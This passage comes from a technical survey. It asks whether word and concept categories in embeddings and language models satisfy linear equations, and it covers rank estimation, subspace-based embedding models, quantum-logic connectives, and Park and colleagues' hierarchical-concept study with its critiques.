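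Gavish and Donoho (2013), in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*, derived a good cut-off for the singular values of large, low-rank matrices with independent noise of standard deviation σ in every entry. In an n × n matrix, noise alone produces singular values of up to about 2√n σ, and their cut-off is slightly higher, at (4/√3)√n σ ≈ 2.31√n σ. If σ is unknown, the cut-off is 2.858 times the median singular value. For 200 embeddings with 4,096 entries each, their formula gives a cut-off of about 96σ.

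This rule minimises the error in reconstructing the noise-free matrix, which can mean getting the rank wrong. In one of their examples, a 100 × 100 matrix has two real components, of sizes 1.7 and 2.5, and noise with singular values up to about 2. The noise inflates the real components to about 2.3 and 2.9. The cut-off is 2.31, so the rule will often remove the smaller component, whose direction the noise has made too inaccurate to help the reconstruction. When this happens in a concept's data matrix, the concept seems to have one more equation than it does. The rule also assumes that noise is equally strong in all directions, which may not be true of real embeddings.

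Another remedy is to count each small singular value as a fraction of a direction. The best-known measure of this kind, Roy and Vetterli's effective rank, divides each singular value by the sum of them all, treats the results as probabilities, and takes the exponential of their entropy. *OpticalRec* (2026) uses it to check whether a recommendation system's embeddings have collapsed into a few directions. The participation ratio instead squares the singular values to get λ₁, λ₂, …, and computes (Σλ)²/Σλ². *Native Hierarchical and Compositional Representations with Subspace Embeddings* (Moreira, Marinho and colleagues, 2025) uses "effective rank" for a different quantity, in which a direction with singular value s counts as s²/(s² + 0.2).

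These measures give different results for a matrix with singular values 10, 10, 10 and 1:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Exact rank | 4 |
| Numerical rank with a tolerance of 2 | 3 |
| Roy and Vetterli's effective rank | 3.34 |
| Participation ratio | 3.02 |
| Effective rank as defined by Moreira and colleagues | 3.83 |

*Optimal Estimation of Schatten Norms of a rectangular Matrix* (2021) notes that Roy and Vetterli's measure and several related ones match the exact rank when the non-zero singular values are equal, but otherwise differ in how much weight they give to the small ones. Comparing effective ranks between papers without checking the formulas is therefore risky.

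*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that when the participation ratio is, for example, 10, the 10 directions with the most variation typically account for 70–80% of the variance. Subtracting the participation ratio from d would therefore treat as fixed many quantities that vary quite a lot among the instances.

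Noise affects the participation ratio too. Suppose a concept's instances vary in 10 of 4,096 directions, with variance 1 in each, and noise adds a variance of 0.01 in every direction. The noise is small in each direction, but there are so many directions that the participation ratio rises from 10 to about 245. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes this bias in embeddings averaged over many contexts, and reports that the variance that produces the noise differed by a factor of 700 between training runs. It corrects the bias by splitting the contexts into two halves and using only the variation that the averages from both halves share, so that independent noise cancels out on average.

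Having too few examples has the opposite effect. Under simplifying assumptions, Chun and colleagues show that

1/measured ratio ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/true ratio,

where P is the number of inputs and Q is the number of neurons sampled from a much larger population. In a language model, researchers can record all the neurons in a layer, so P is usually what matters. With 200 examples and a true ratio of 200, the measured ratio would be about 100.

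Much of this error comes from averages in which an example is multiplied by itself, so their corrected estimate uses only products of different examples. They tested it on Llama 3, a language model from Meta, with up to 483 sentences in each of nine languages and embeddings of 4,096 entries. With a tenth of the sentences, the ordinary estimate was much too low, while the corrected one stayed close to its value for the full set. The dimension also rose towards the middle layers and then fell, so an estimate from one layer may not apply to another.

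### The sample-size trap

Having few examples causes a more basic problem for counting equations. Any n points lie in an affine subspace of dimension at most n − 1, just as two points lie on a line and three lie on a plane. Any 200 words in a 4,096-dimensional space therefore satisfy at least 4,096 − 199 = 3,897 independent equations exactly, whether they are all animals or are picked at random from a dictionary. With only 50 words, the minimum rises to 4,047, so a concept seems more specific when we have fewer examples of it. If a study had 200 animals and 50 vehicles, "vehicle" could appear to have the higher rank for this reason alone.

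*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* makes a similar criticism, arguing that some published results about concepts in language models are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces. These results concern directions at right angles to each other and categories that form polytopes, the higher-dimensional counterparts of polygons and polyhedra.

An equation is evidence about a concept only if it also holds for members that weren't used to find it. Suppose embeddings vary equally in all 4,096 directions, and we fit equations to 200 random words. The equations hold exactly for those words, but on average about 95% of a new word's squared distance from the mean lies in directions that the equations wrongly treat as fixed. Real embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others, so even equations fitted to random words may fit new words fairly well. The equations for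 "animal" are therefore evidence about animals only if unseen animals come closer to satisfying them than unrelated words do.

The choice of unseen members also matters. A spaniel is an easy test if the equations come from data that include beagles and poodles. Appapogu and colleagues test methods for steering language models on two kinds of split. Five splits hold out a whole category, such as all mammals, and another five hold out individual members from every category. Holding out a category is the harder test, because an equation that holds only for reptiles and birds should fail on mammals.

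Steering experiments with sets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 dimensions also didn't determine a concept's rank. For the methods that fit an affine subspace, scores were generally stable across these sizes, with slight improvements for some concepts. In a 4,096-dimensional space, sets of these sizes correspond to between 4,080 and 4,095 equations. Each set could consist mostly of points that represent animals without containing every animal.

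Broad concepts need the most data. If "animal" has 20 equations in 4,096 dimensions, its instances can vary in the other 4,076, and we need at least 4,077 examples to rule out every accidental equation, meaning one that holds for the sampled examples but not for all animals. With 200 examples, at least 3,877 accidental equations hold alongside the 20 real ones.

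## Embedding models trained to obey the equations

Finding a concept's equations in a trained network can take thousands of examples. Several researchers have instead chosen the form of the equations first and then trained embeddings to satisfy them. Their models show that embeddings can have this geometry and still be useful, but not that a network trained for another purpose, such as predicting the next word, develops it by itself.

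### Subspaces in pattern recognition and search

Around 1970, Satosi Watanabe and Taizo Iijima independently proposed giving each class of images its own subspace. Souza, Sogi and colleagues (2021) review the method in *Grassmannian learning mutual subspace method for image set recognition*. For each class, the method finds the m perpendicular directions that best fit the examples, measured from the origin, and makes them the columns of a matrix V. It assigns a new image x to the class with the largest ‖Vᵀx‖, the length of x's projection onto that class's subspace.

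The class with the longest projection also has the nearest subspace, by Pythagoras' theorem. Each subspace is the solution set of d − m equations of the form a · x = 0, so the image goes to the class whose equations it comes closest to satisfying.

Because the right-hand side is zero, every subspace passes through the origin. We can still represent affine subspaces by adding an extra entry of 1 to every embedding. The equation a · x = b then becomes (a, −b) · (x, 1) = 0, so an affine subspace in d dimensions is a slice of a linear subspace in d + 1 dimensions.

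Subspaces fitted to one class at a time ignore the other classes. Kohonen's learning subspace method therefore goes through the training examples one by one and rotates the subspaces. To move a subspace with basis V towards an example x, it replaces V with V + αxxᵀV, where α sets the step size. Suppose a class is the horizontal line through (1, 0), x is (0.6, 0.8) and α is 0.5. The new line passes through (1.18, 0.24), about 11 degrees closer to x. If the method misclassifies x, it also rotates the wrong class's subspace away from x by subtracting αxxᵀV instead of adding it.

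The result depends on the order of the examples, because later ones tend to cancel the effect of earlier ones. Erkki Oja, who also wrote *Subspace methods of pattern recognition* (1983), fixed this by averaging the updates over many examples. The researcher still had to choose the dimension m.

Widdows and Peters applied subspaces to word vectors in 2003. They drew on the quantum logic that Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann published in 1936, in which statements correspond to subspaces instead of sets. In *Quantum Mathematics in Artificial Intelligence*, Widdows, Kitto and Cohen (2021) give the example of the word "suit", whose vector mixes the senses "lawsuit" and "garment". Someone searching for clothes can remove the legal sense by projecting the vector for "suit" onto the subspace perpendicular to "lawsuit".

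Suppose the legal sense lies along (1, 0) and the clothing sense along (0, 1), so that "suit" is (1, 1). The projection turns "suit" into (0, 1). The query's dot product with a document about attorneys at (0.9, 0.1) then falls from 1 to 0.1, even if the document never uses the word "lawsuit". This method reduced the number of synonyms and related words in the results by up to 76% compared with filters that exclude only the unwanted word.

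### One subspace for each type of entity

In *Entity Embeddings with Conceptual Subspaces as a Basis for Plausible Reasoning*, Jameel and Schockaert (2016) trained embeddings of 1.3 million people, places and things so that all entities of one type lie close to a shared affine subspace. Training minimises

J = αJ_text + (1 − α)(J_type + J_rel) + βJ_reg,

where α and β set the relative importance of the terms.

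The text term works like GloVe. It gives every word a vector and adjusts the embeddings so that the dot product of an entity's vector and a word's vector predicts the logarithm of how often the word occurs near the entity in Wikipedia. An entity's position along a word's direction therefore reflects how strongly the two are associated in the text.

The type term gives each type, such as "house", a set of corner points p₀, p₁, …, p_n, where n = 300 is the dimension of the embedding space. For every house with embedding p, it adds the penalty

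‖p − (λ₀p₀ + λ₁p₁ + … + λ_np_n)‖²,

where the weights λ are chosen separately for each house, cannot be negative and sum to 1. This penalty is zero when the house lies in the region enclosed by the corner points. By itself the term has no effect, because 301 points placed far enough apart can enclose every entity in the space.

The regularisation term makes the corner points lie in as few dimensions as possible. Let M be the matrix with rows p₁ − p₀, p₂ − p₀ and so on. Its rank is the dimension of the flat set that the points span. Because the rows are differences, this set need not pass through the origin. Rank is hard to minimise directly because it is an integer, and small adjustments to the points usually don't change it. Jameel and Schockaert therefore penalise the nuclear norm of M, the sum of its singular values.

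The nuclear norm tends to produce low ranks because reducing any singular value by 0.1 lowers the penalty by the same amount, whether the value is 10 or 0.2. Directions that contribute little to the fit therefore shrink to zero. A penalty on the squared singular values would have much less effect on values that were already small.

The relation term handles facts such as "Spielberg directed *Jurassic Park*". It represents the relation as a vector r and encourages the point for Spielberg, shifted by r, to lie in the same low-dimensional flat set as all of his films, so that each director's films form a small concept.

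After training, the types had the following dimensions. The last column subtracts the dimension from 300.

| Type | Entities | Dimensions | Equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 191,211 | 288 | 12 |
| Railway station | 4,120 | 121 | 179 |
| House | 2,762 | 136 | 164 |
| Building | 1,269 | 52 | 248 |
| Automobile | 31 | 12 | 288 |
| Candy | 10 | 2 | 298 |

Jameel and Schockaert note that houses span more dimensions than railway stations, although there are fewer houses, and suggest that houses are more varied. The number of examples also matters, since ten kinds of candy could not span more than nine dimensions. The dimensions don't follow the hierarchy of everyday concepts either. Houses are buildings, but the houses span 136 dimensions and the buildings only 52, so the space for houses cannot fit inside the space for buildings. The data contained more houses than buildings, so many of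 the houses can't have been labelled as buildings, and gaps like this in the type labels limit how good the model's equations can be.

Jameel and Schockaert tested whether the embeddings captured numerical properties that training had not used explicitly, such as a country's population or a person's date of birth. For each of 73 combinations of a property and a type, they fitted a direction on some entities and used it to rank others. The five countries ranked as most populous were China, India, the USA, the Soviet Union and Brazil.

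The full model's predicted rankings had an average correlation of 0.319 with the true ones, which is weak but higher than the 0.213 of the best competing method. Removing the type constraint lowered the correlation to 0.266, eliminating about half of this advantage. With the text term alone, the correlation was 0.254.

The subspaces also helped the model generalise slightly better from examples. Given some entities that shared a property, such as films by one director, the model ranked other entities of the same type by their distance from the examples' mean. Of the top five, 61% had the property, compared with 58% for the text-only version. The small difference suggests that membership in such groups depends largely on closeness, which ordinary embeddings already capture.

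### Equations for relations

Min and colleagues apply the equations to pairs of entities in TransINT, their model of relations such as "is father of". An older model, TransE, represents a relation by one vector r and places the entities so that h + r ≈ t for every true fact, where h is the first entity (the father) and t the second (the child). If Tom has two children, both should then be at the same point, h + r. TransINT avoids this by fixing only part of the difference between the two entities:

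P(t − h) = r,

where P projects onto the relation's readout space.

Suppose the embedding space has three dimensions, and "is parent of" requires the first entry of t − h to be 2, so the differences that satisfy it form a plane. "Is father of" also requires the second entry to be 1, which leaves the line (2, 1, q) inside that plane. For "parent", P keeps only the first entry and sets the others to zero, and r is (2, 0, 0). For "father", P keeps the first two entries and sets the third to zero, and r is (2, 1, 0). The embeddings of Tom's children can differ in q, so they no longer have to coincide.

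Min and colleagues use "rank" in the opposite sense. In this example, "father" has rank 1 and "parent" has rank 2 in their terminology, although t − h must satisfy two equations for "father" and only one for "parent".

TransINT guarantees that every father is a parent by sharing parameters. A narrower relation inherits the equations of the broader one and adds its own. If P_b and r_b belong to the broader relation and P_n to the narrower one, the narrower relation's vector is

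r_n = r_b + (P_n − P_b)x,

where x is a vector that training can adjust freely. The added part is perpendicular to the broader relation's readout space, so projecting r_n onto that space always gives r_b. In the example, x can change the second entry required of a father but not the first.

The sharing also reduces the amount of training data needed. TransINT scores a possible fact by its error ‖P(t − h) − r‖. If t − h is (2.3, 0.6, 7), the error is 0.5 for "father" and 0.3 for "parent". The error for the broader relation is never larger than for the narrower one, so training on "Tom is Harry's father" also limits the error for "Tom is Harry's parent", even if that fact is missing from the training data.

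TransINT can guarantee that one relation implies another, but not that two relations exclude each other. For example, "is mother of" needs a different readout space from "is father of", so suppose it requires the first and third entries to be 2 and 1. Its line (2, q, 1) crosses the father line at (2, 1, 1), and a pair with this difference would satisfy both relations. The same happens in higher dimensions, because the two relations share only the "parent" equations, on which they agree. Only the positions of the entities can therefore keep fathers and mothers apart.

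A relation that works both ways, such as "is married to", causes another problem. Both P(t − h) = r and P(h − t) = r must hold, so r must be 0. But then the equation also holds when h = t, which implies that everyone is married to themselves. Any model that uses only differences in this way has the same problem.

Min and colleagues tested TransINT on FB122, a dataset with 122 relations, 47 rules, and facts about people, places and sports. The task was to rank all the candidates for the missing entity in a fact. The mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1 divided by the correct answer's position, so always ranking it second gives 0.5. The filtered version ignores any other correct answers ranked above the one being tested.

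| Model | Use of rules | Filtered mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| TransH | None | 0.460 |
| TransR | None | 0.523 |
| KALE | Encourages embeddings to follow them | 0.523 |
| TransINT | Guarantees them by construction | 0.655 |

TransINT's score fell to 0.620 when the researchers stopped using the rules to exclude implied facts from the false training examples. TransH is the closest comparison because it also projects onto a subspace and has the same number of parameters, but it gives each relation a separate hyperplane.

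It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the nested geometry. The scores for the other models come from an earlier paper, so differences in training could have contributed. In a related test, where models classified facts as true or false, TransINT had an average precision of 0.752 on relations that appeared in none of the rules, while KALE had 0.677 over all relations. Inherited equations don't directly constrain relations without rules, so something else may also have helped.

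Min and colleagues also looked for connections between relations beyond those in the rules. They measured the angle between the solution sets of different relations and found that most were nearly perpendicular, as random directions in 50 or 100 dimensions would be. But "place of birth" was only 23 degrees from "nationality" and 47 degrees from "place lived". Pairs between 20 and 60 degrees apart were often related in meaning, or one implied the other. This alignment came from the training data rather than from a rule, though the model's design had already made every relation flat.

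### Broader concepts with more dimensions

Moreira and colleagues represent each concept by a linear subspace whose dimension changes during training. Broader concepts should get more dimensions, and therefore fewer equations. For example, "dog" might be a line inside a plane for "animal". All the subspaces pass through the origin, so every equation has zero on the right-hand side.

For each concept, training adjusts a matrix X whose columns span the subspace. The exact projection onto this subspace would count a direction fully, however small its singular value s, and the dimension would jump when s reached zero. Their soft projection

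P̃ = X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ

instead gives each direction the weight it has in their effective rank, s²/(s² + λ) with λ = 0.2, so training can gradually add or remove a dimension.

To measure how far concept i lies inside concept j, they use

inclusion = Tr(PᵢPⱼ)/Tr(Pᵢ),

where the trace Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and, for an exact projection, equals the dimension of its subspace. If "dog" is the horizontal axis and "animal" is a plane that contains it, the inclusion of "dog" in "animal" is 1/1 = 1, while that of "animal" in "dog" is 1/2. The cosine between two vectors is the same in both directions, so it can't make this distinction.

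They trained these subspaces on WordNet's 82,115 nouns and 663,508 direct and indirect "is a" links. Ranking linked pairs against unlinked ones by how much their subspaces overlapped gave an average precision of 98.6%, compared with 95.1% for ordinary vectors. The test used the same links as the training, so it measured how well the embeddings stored the hierarchy, not whether they could predict new links. Each concept had a 128 × 128 matrix, or 16,384 numbers, while each ordinary vector had 128.

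The effective rank had a correlation of 0.68 with a noun's level in the hierarchy, even though training had not indicated which noun in a linked pair was broader, since the overlap Tr(PᵢPⱼ) is the same in both directions. The training rule may explain this, because it expands each subspace in directions that linked concepts have and it lacks, and a broad noun such as "entity" has links to thousands of others. The extra dimensions thus reflect the number and variety of links that people put into WordNet, and a language model trained on plain text has no such list.

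A harder test held out some of the indirect links. After training on all the direct links and 10% of the indirect ones, the 128-dimensional subspaces had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 94.3 on the held-out links, compared with 89.4 for the next best method, which uses half-spaces. With half of the indirect links in training, the half-space method was slightly ahead, at 97.0 against 95.5. The subspaces helped most when the model had to infer many of the links.

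The researchers then compared the embeddings with people's judgements, using 2,163 noun pairs from a dataset called HyperLex. People rated from 0 to 10 how far the first noun was a type of the second. The inclusion scores had a rank correlation of 0.683 with the ratings, compared with 0.590 for a method that represents each concept by a Gaussian distribution and 0.389 for ordinary vectors. The ordinary vectors had only five dimensions, so they were also much smaller than the embeddings being tested.

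Moreira and colleagues represented whole sentences as subspaces by adding a component that converted the output of an existing language encoder. They trained it on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the first sentence may or may not imply the second. The best version was 91.9% accurate, compared with 91.7% for a classifier using ordinary vectors from the same encoder. The subspace for a more specific sentence tended to lie inside the subspace for a more general one, and the effective rank rose from "A red car drives down the street" to "A vehicle is on the road" to "A vehicle". This nesting made the relation between sentences easier to interpret but did not make the classifier much more accurate.

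### "Or"

The conjunction of two concepts is the intersection of their solution sets, which is flat. The union of those sets usually isn't flat, so quantum logic represents disjunction by the smallest subspace that contains both. For two lines through the origin, this is the plane through them, and most of its points lie on neither line.

The same idea works for affine subspaces. In the earlier four-dimensional example, dogs lay on the line (3, 1, 2, q) and cats on (2, 2, 1, q). The smallest affine subspace containing both lines consists of the points

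(2 + s, 2 − s, 1 + s, q).

All these points have an aliveness of 4 and an animality of 3, and their dogness can be anything, so they make up exactly the plane for "animal". The equations for "dog or cat" are the ones that both concepts imply, without the one on which they disagree, so the category also includes horses. Combining concepts this way is useful for finding a broader category, but wrong for a pet shop that sells only dogs and cats.

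Widdows and colleagues illustrate the difference with a sentence about a journey of "70 or 80 miles" on buses that leave "at 9am or 11am". A distance of 74 miles fits the description, but no one would expect a bus at 10am. The flat version of "or" suits the distance better than the bus times, but even there it includes too much. The smallest affine subspace containing 70 and 80 is the whole number line, which also contains 500.

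This "or" also breaks the rule of ordinary logic that "horse and (dog or cat)" means the same as "(horse and dog) or (horse and cat)". Suppose horses have a dogness of −4. They then lie in the plane for "dog or cat", so the first expression includes every horse. The second includes nothing, because no point has two different values of dogness.

### "Not"

The points outside a plane do not form a flat set, so quantum logic also replaces the ordinary "not" with the orthogonal complement, which contains all the vectors perpendicular to the concept. If "animal" is the plane of the first two axes in three dimensions, "not animal" is the third axis. The vector (1, 0, 1) is in neither, whereas in ordinary logic everything is either an animal or not an animal.

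If a concept has r independent equations, its complement has dimension r and needs d − r equations, so a narrow concept has a broad negation. In *Towards logical negation for compositional distributional semantics* (2020), for example, "dog" is a line and "not dog" spans the remaining dimensions.

Some of the usual rules still hold. *Subspace Representations for Soft Set Operations and Sentence Similarities* (2022) notes that negating a concept twice gives the original, and that "not (A or B)" is the same as "(not A) and (not B)". The soft projections of Moreira and colleagues follow logical rules only approximately. If a direction has weight 0.8 in "dog", it has weight 0.2 in "not dog" and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 in "dog and not dog", which should be empty.

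Orthogonal negation is less natural for the general equation Ax = b. If "dark red" means a redness of 8, then "not dark red" should include all points with any other redness, which make up the rest of the space. A perpendicular line would instead contain exactly one point of each redness, including 8. The orthogonal complement works as a negation only when every concept passes through the origin and concepts differ by direction.

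Unlike "and" and "or", "not" also depends on the choice of coordinates. Suppose "dog" lies along (1, 0) and "not dog" along (0, 1), and we change coordinates by replacing (x, y) with (x + y, y). "Dog" stays along (1, 0), but the inputs that were in "not dog" now lie along (1, 1), which isn't perpendicular to (1, 0). "Perpendicular" has a definite meaning in a model trained with dot products between subspaces, but it may not in an ordinary network's internal coordinates.

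Moreira and colleagues tested negation with 150 descriptions of scenes, such as two children eating sandwiches on a picnic blanket. They combined simpler statements into new ones of the form "A and not B", some supported by the scene and others contradicted by it. Training had included no such combinations. The subspace models scored a supported combination higher than a contradicted one 90–96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

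Ordinary vectors reached only 49–69%, with the "not" formed by subtracting the vector for B. The classifier had been trained on vectors for complete sentences, so these differences were unfamiliar inputs. The comparison did not try having an encoder read the whole negated sentence, although Moreira and colleagues cite other benchmarks on which ordinary encoders handle negation poorly. The result is good evidence that a model built from subspaces can combine concepts it has only seen separately. It is weak evidence about whether ordinary encoders represent concepts as subspaces, because subtracting two vectors is a poor test of that.

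## Whether word categories in language models satisfy linear equations

The embedding models above satisfy linear equations because researchers designed or trained them to. A language model learns only to predict the next word, so any equations its embeddings satisfy must come from that task. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024), Park, Choe, Jiang and Veitch worked out when a category such as "animal" would satisfy a linear equation, and tested more than 900 categories. The paper is a sequel to Park, Choe and Veitch's paper on the linear representation hypothesis.

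### Why perfect steering requires an equation

The probability of word y is proportional to exp(λ · γ(y)), where λ is the context's embedding and γ(y) is the word's unembedding vector. If λ · γ is 7 for "dog" and 5 for "cat", then "dog" is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as "cat". Adding a vector ℓ to the context embedding changes the logarithm of this ratio by ℓ · (γ(dog) − γ(cat)) in every context.

Park and colleagues define a linear representation of "is an animal" as a vector that, when added to any context, makes animal words more likely without changing the relative probabilities of two animals or of two non-animals. The vector must also not affect any concept that can vary independently, such as whether the text is in French or English. A vector that favoured mammals over birds would not qualify, because it would partly represent "mammal".

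Their first theorem follows quickly. If adding ℓ doesn't change the relative probability of "dog" and "cat", then ℓ · γ(dog) = ℓ · γ(cat). The same holds for every pair of animals, so all animal words have the same dot product with ℓ. All non-animal words also share a value, which must be lower because ℓ favours animals over non-animals. Moving the origin of the unembedding space sets that lower value to 0 without changing any probabilities. If ℓ has length 1 and g(y) is the word's vector measured from the new origin,

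ℓ · g(y) = b if y is an animal word, and 0 if it is not.

The first case has the form a · x = b, so the animal words lie on a hyperplane. The non-animal words lie on a parallel one.

The theorem describes what perfect steering would require, but does not show that any model has a vector that meets this requirement. The requirement is strict, since "chihuahua" and "dog" would need exactly the same dot product with the vector for "animal". Park and colleagues expect trained models to meet it only approximately, with dot products scattered around b and 0 and a spread much smaller than b.

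### Counting the equations of nested categories

Suppose perfect vectors exist for "living thing", "animal", "mammal" and "dog". The word "poodle" belongs to all four categories and satisfies four equations.

These equations are independent. To see why, suppose some weighted sum of the four vectors is zero. An oak is a living thing but not an animal, and a rock is none of the four, so the difference g(oak) − g(rock) has a positive dot product with the first vector and a zero dot product with the others. The first vector's weight must therefore be zero. Replacing "oak" with "trout", "cat" and "poodle" in turn shows that the other weights are zero too. In general, the narrowest of k strictly nested categories satisfies at least k independent equations, so their solution set has dimension at most d − k.

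A category at depth k in the hierarchy usually satisfies more than k equations, because the theorem also fixes the values for categories to which a word does not belong. Every word for a dog has the value 0 for "bird", "vehicle" and "plant". A category's rank can therefore be much larger than its depth. "Animal" could have a rank in the hundreds because all its members have the value 0 for categories such as "tool", "country" and "disease".

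"Dog" would still have a higher rank than "mammal", but the exact ranks would depend on how many categories we had vectors for. The theorem also gives "not an animal" its own equation, even though this category contains almost the whole vocabulary. So rank is again reliable only for comparing two categories when one contains the other.

### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues' second theorem is about angles, which depend on the choice of coordinates. Their earlier paper proposed coordinates in which concepts that can vary independently, such as gender (male or female) and language (French or English), have perpendicular vectors. They call the dot product in these coordinates the causal inner product.

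To estimate the coordinates, they whiten the unembedding vectors:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ]),

where the mean E[γ] and the covariance matrix Cov(γ) come from the whole vocabulary. After whitening, the vocabulary has mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction. For example, if two uncorrelated coordinates have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, whitening divides the first by 10 and the second by 0.1. As before, a compensating change to the context embeddings keeps the model's output the same.

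Some evidence suggests that whitening helps. When Park and colleagues centred the vectors without whitening them, the angles their theorem predicts did not appear. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) describes training sparse autoencoders, networks that break each vector down into a few features, on an unembedding matrix. Without whitening, the features had no coherent meaning. But whitening uses only the spread of the vocabulary, not information about which concepts can vary independently, so it may not give the causal inner product exactly.

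For the second theorem, let ℓ_animal and ℓ_mammal be the two categories' vectors, each scaled to have length equal to its own b. The theorem states that

ℓ_animal · (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0.

Adding the difference ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal changes whether an animal is represented as a mammal. Adding ℓ_animal must not change this, so the two vectors are perpendicular under the causal inner product. For the same reason, ℓ_animal is perpendicular to ℓ_bird − ℓ_mammal. In a longer chain of nested categories, the differences between successive categories are perpendicular to one another.

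This adds no new equations, but it determines how the solution sets are arranged. Let ℓ_animal be (2, 0, 0) and ℓ_mammal be (2, 1, 0). With this scaling, each member's dot product with its category's vector is b², the vector's squared length, so animals satisfy 2x₁ = 4 and mammals satisfy both that equation and 2x₁ + x₂ = 5. The mammals lie on the line (2, 1, q), whose closest point to the origin is the mammal vector, (2, 1, 0). We can replace the second equation with x₂ = 1, whose row is perpendicular to the first equation's row. Each level of the hierarchy thus fixes a quantity along a new perpendicular direction without changing the earlier ones.

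The vectors for "mammal", "bird" and "fish" form the corners of a triangle, and larger sets of categories form polytopes. Park and colleagues prove that all words in the same one of these three categories have the same projection onto the plane spanned by the differences between the three vectors. In terms of Ax = b, the choice between k categories is a concept whose matrix A has up to k − 1 independent rows, and each category is one valuation b. This is close to Rajendran and colleagues' definition of a concept.

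### The WordNet test

To test the theory, Park and colleagues used Gemma-2B, a Google language model with a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and 2,048-dimensional embeddings. They took categories from WordNet and assigned each one all the words below it in the hierarchy, including plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms. They kept only categories with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, which left 593 for nouns and 364 for verbs.

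They estimated each category's vector with a form of linear discriminant analysis, which finds a direction along which the category's words are far from the average word but close to each other. The direction is proportional to C⁻¹m, where m is the mean of the category's whitened vectors and C is their covariance matrix. Most categories have far fewer words than the space has dimensions, so they used a standard correction that pulls the estimate of C towards equal variance in all directions. Using m itself as the vector gave a wider spread of values.

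The theory predicts that a category's fitted vector will give a score of 1 to words in the category and 0 to other words. The average score for the training words is exactly 1 because of how the vector is fitted, so the prediction has to be tested on new words. Park and colleagues fitted each vector to 70% of a category's words and scored the remaining 30%. For most categories, the average was close to 1 for the held-out words and close to 0 for random words. When they shuffled the word vectors among the words, the held-out average dropped to about 0. The results for LLaMA-3-8B were similar.

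The words in a category therefore share something that a single vector can detect. However, the test was made easier because forms of the same word could be split between the training and test sets. For example, "dogs" could be a test word when "dog" and "Dog" were training words.

A steering test better shows how closely the equations hold. Park and colleagues took the difference between two categories' vectors, scaled it to length 1, and added it to the context embeddings. The table shows the average change in the log ratio of two words' probabilities, with the standard deviation across word pairs.

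| Vector added | Change for that pair of categories | Subcategories that should not change | Change for the subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal and reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| Fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal and food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete and player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The first vector made animals about 170 times as likely relative to plants, and on average it hardly changed the balance between mammals and reptiles. The standard deviation for mammals and reptiles would be 0 if the equation held exactly, but it was 1.22, so the relative probability of a particular mammal and a particular reptile typically changed by a factor of up to about 3.4 in either direction.

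A standard deviation of 1.22 for pairs corresponds to about 0.86 for single words. Whitening gives the whole vocabulary a standard deviation of 1 along every direction, so mammals and reptiles vary along the plant-to-animal direction almost as much as words in general. They stand out because their average is far from that of plants. The table includes the words used to fit the vectors, so the spread for new words is probably larger.

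In Gemma, the equation gives the centre of a thick slab of animal words. A threshold between plants and animals would describe the same data about as well, but it would define a half-space instead of a hyperplane.

### Whether random categories pass the same tests

One objection is that the angles and polytopes might appear for any categories. Lee and colleagues credit Golechha and Nandi with observing that even random concepts can be nearly perpendicular in high-dimensional spaces. In Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors is typically about 0.02.

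Critics ran the published code on word lists for which the theory should not work. One experiment used five nonsense categories, each of about a hundred unrelated things. The plots showed the same right angles as for animals, and the categories also formed a polytope. The animal categories still produced the right angles and the polytope after the critics replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with random, untrained ones.

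In another experiment, words for joy were roughly perpendicular to the vector for sadness. The critics argued that opposites should point in opposite directions. This result is less damaging, because in the theory "joyful" and "sad" are separate categories, and the theory predicts that words for joy score 0 on the vector for sadness.

The polytopes are weak evidence because almost any three points form a triangle and almost any four form a tetrahedron. The right angles between parents and children can arise from the overlap in their word lists. Suppose all word vectors are perpendicular to each other and have length 1. A parent category contains "dog", "sandwich", "running", "France", "scientist" and "diamond", its child contains the first three, and each category is represented by the mean of its word vectors. The dot product of the two means is 3 × (1/3) × (1/6) = 1/6, and the squared length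 of the parent's mean is also 6 × (1/6)² = 1/6. The difference between child and parent is therefore perpendicular to the parent, even though both categories are arbitrary.

The critics add that whitening pushes word vectors towards this situation, and could make them all perpendicular if the model had at least as many dimensions as words. The equations themselves have the sample-size problem described earlier.

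The final version of the paper includes three controls that address this critique, though it doesn't mention it. Park and colleagues found that parent–child orthogonality remained when they shuffled the word vectors, and traced this to the overlap between the parent's and child's words. They then estimated each category from a separate random 70% of its words, so that a child's training words were no longer all among its parent's. The cosine moved to about −0.2 in the shuffled embeddings but stayed near 0 in the real ones.

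A rough calculation explains the shuffled result. With random vectors, only 70% of the child's sampled words also appear in the parent's sample, so the dot product of the means is 70% of what orthogonality requires. If the parent has twice as many words as the child, the cosine should be about −0.24. This doesn't happen with the real embeddings because animal words share a component whichever ones are sampled. This control therefore gives the same kind of evidence as the held-out words. It doesn't show that "mammal" is a special subset of "animal", since a random half of the animal words should pass too.

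In another control, Park and colleagues replaced each parent with a random category. The cosine was then far from 0, which they took as a sign that high dimensionality alone couldn't explain their result. Lee and colleagues reply that this contrast is nearly trivial. If a child's vector c and a random category's vector r are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between c − r and r is −0.71. Unrelated vectors would therefore give a cosine far from 0 even in an embedding space with no structure.

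Comparing siblings is more informative, because categories like "mammal" and "bird" have few words in common, so overlap can't make their vectors similar. In Gemma, cosines between categories broadly followed distances in WordNet. Sibling vectors were clearly similar, but after shuffling they were almost perpendicular. So the model's word vectors do reflect the hierarchy, even though the right angles between parents and children are poor evidence of it.

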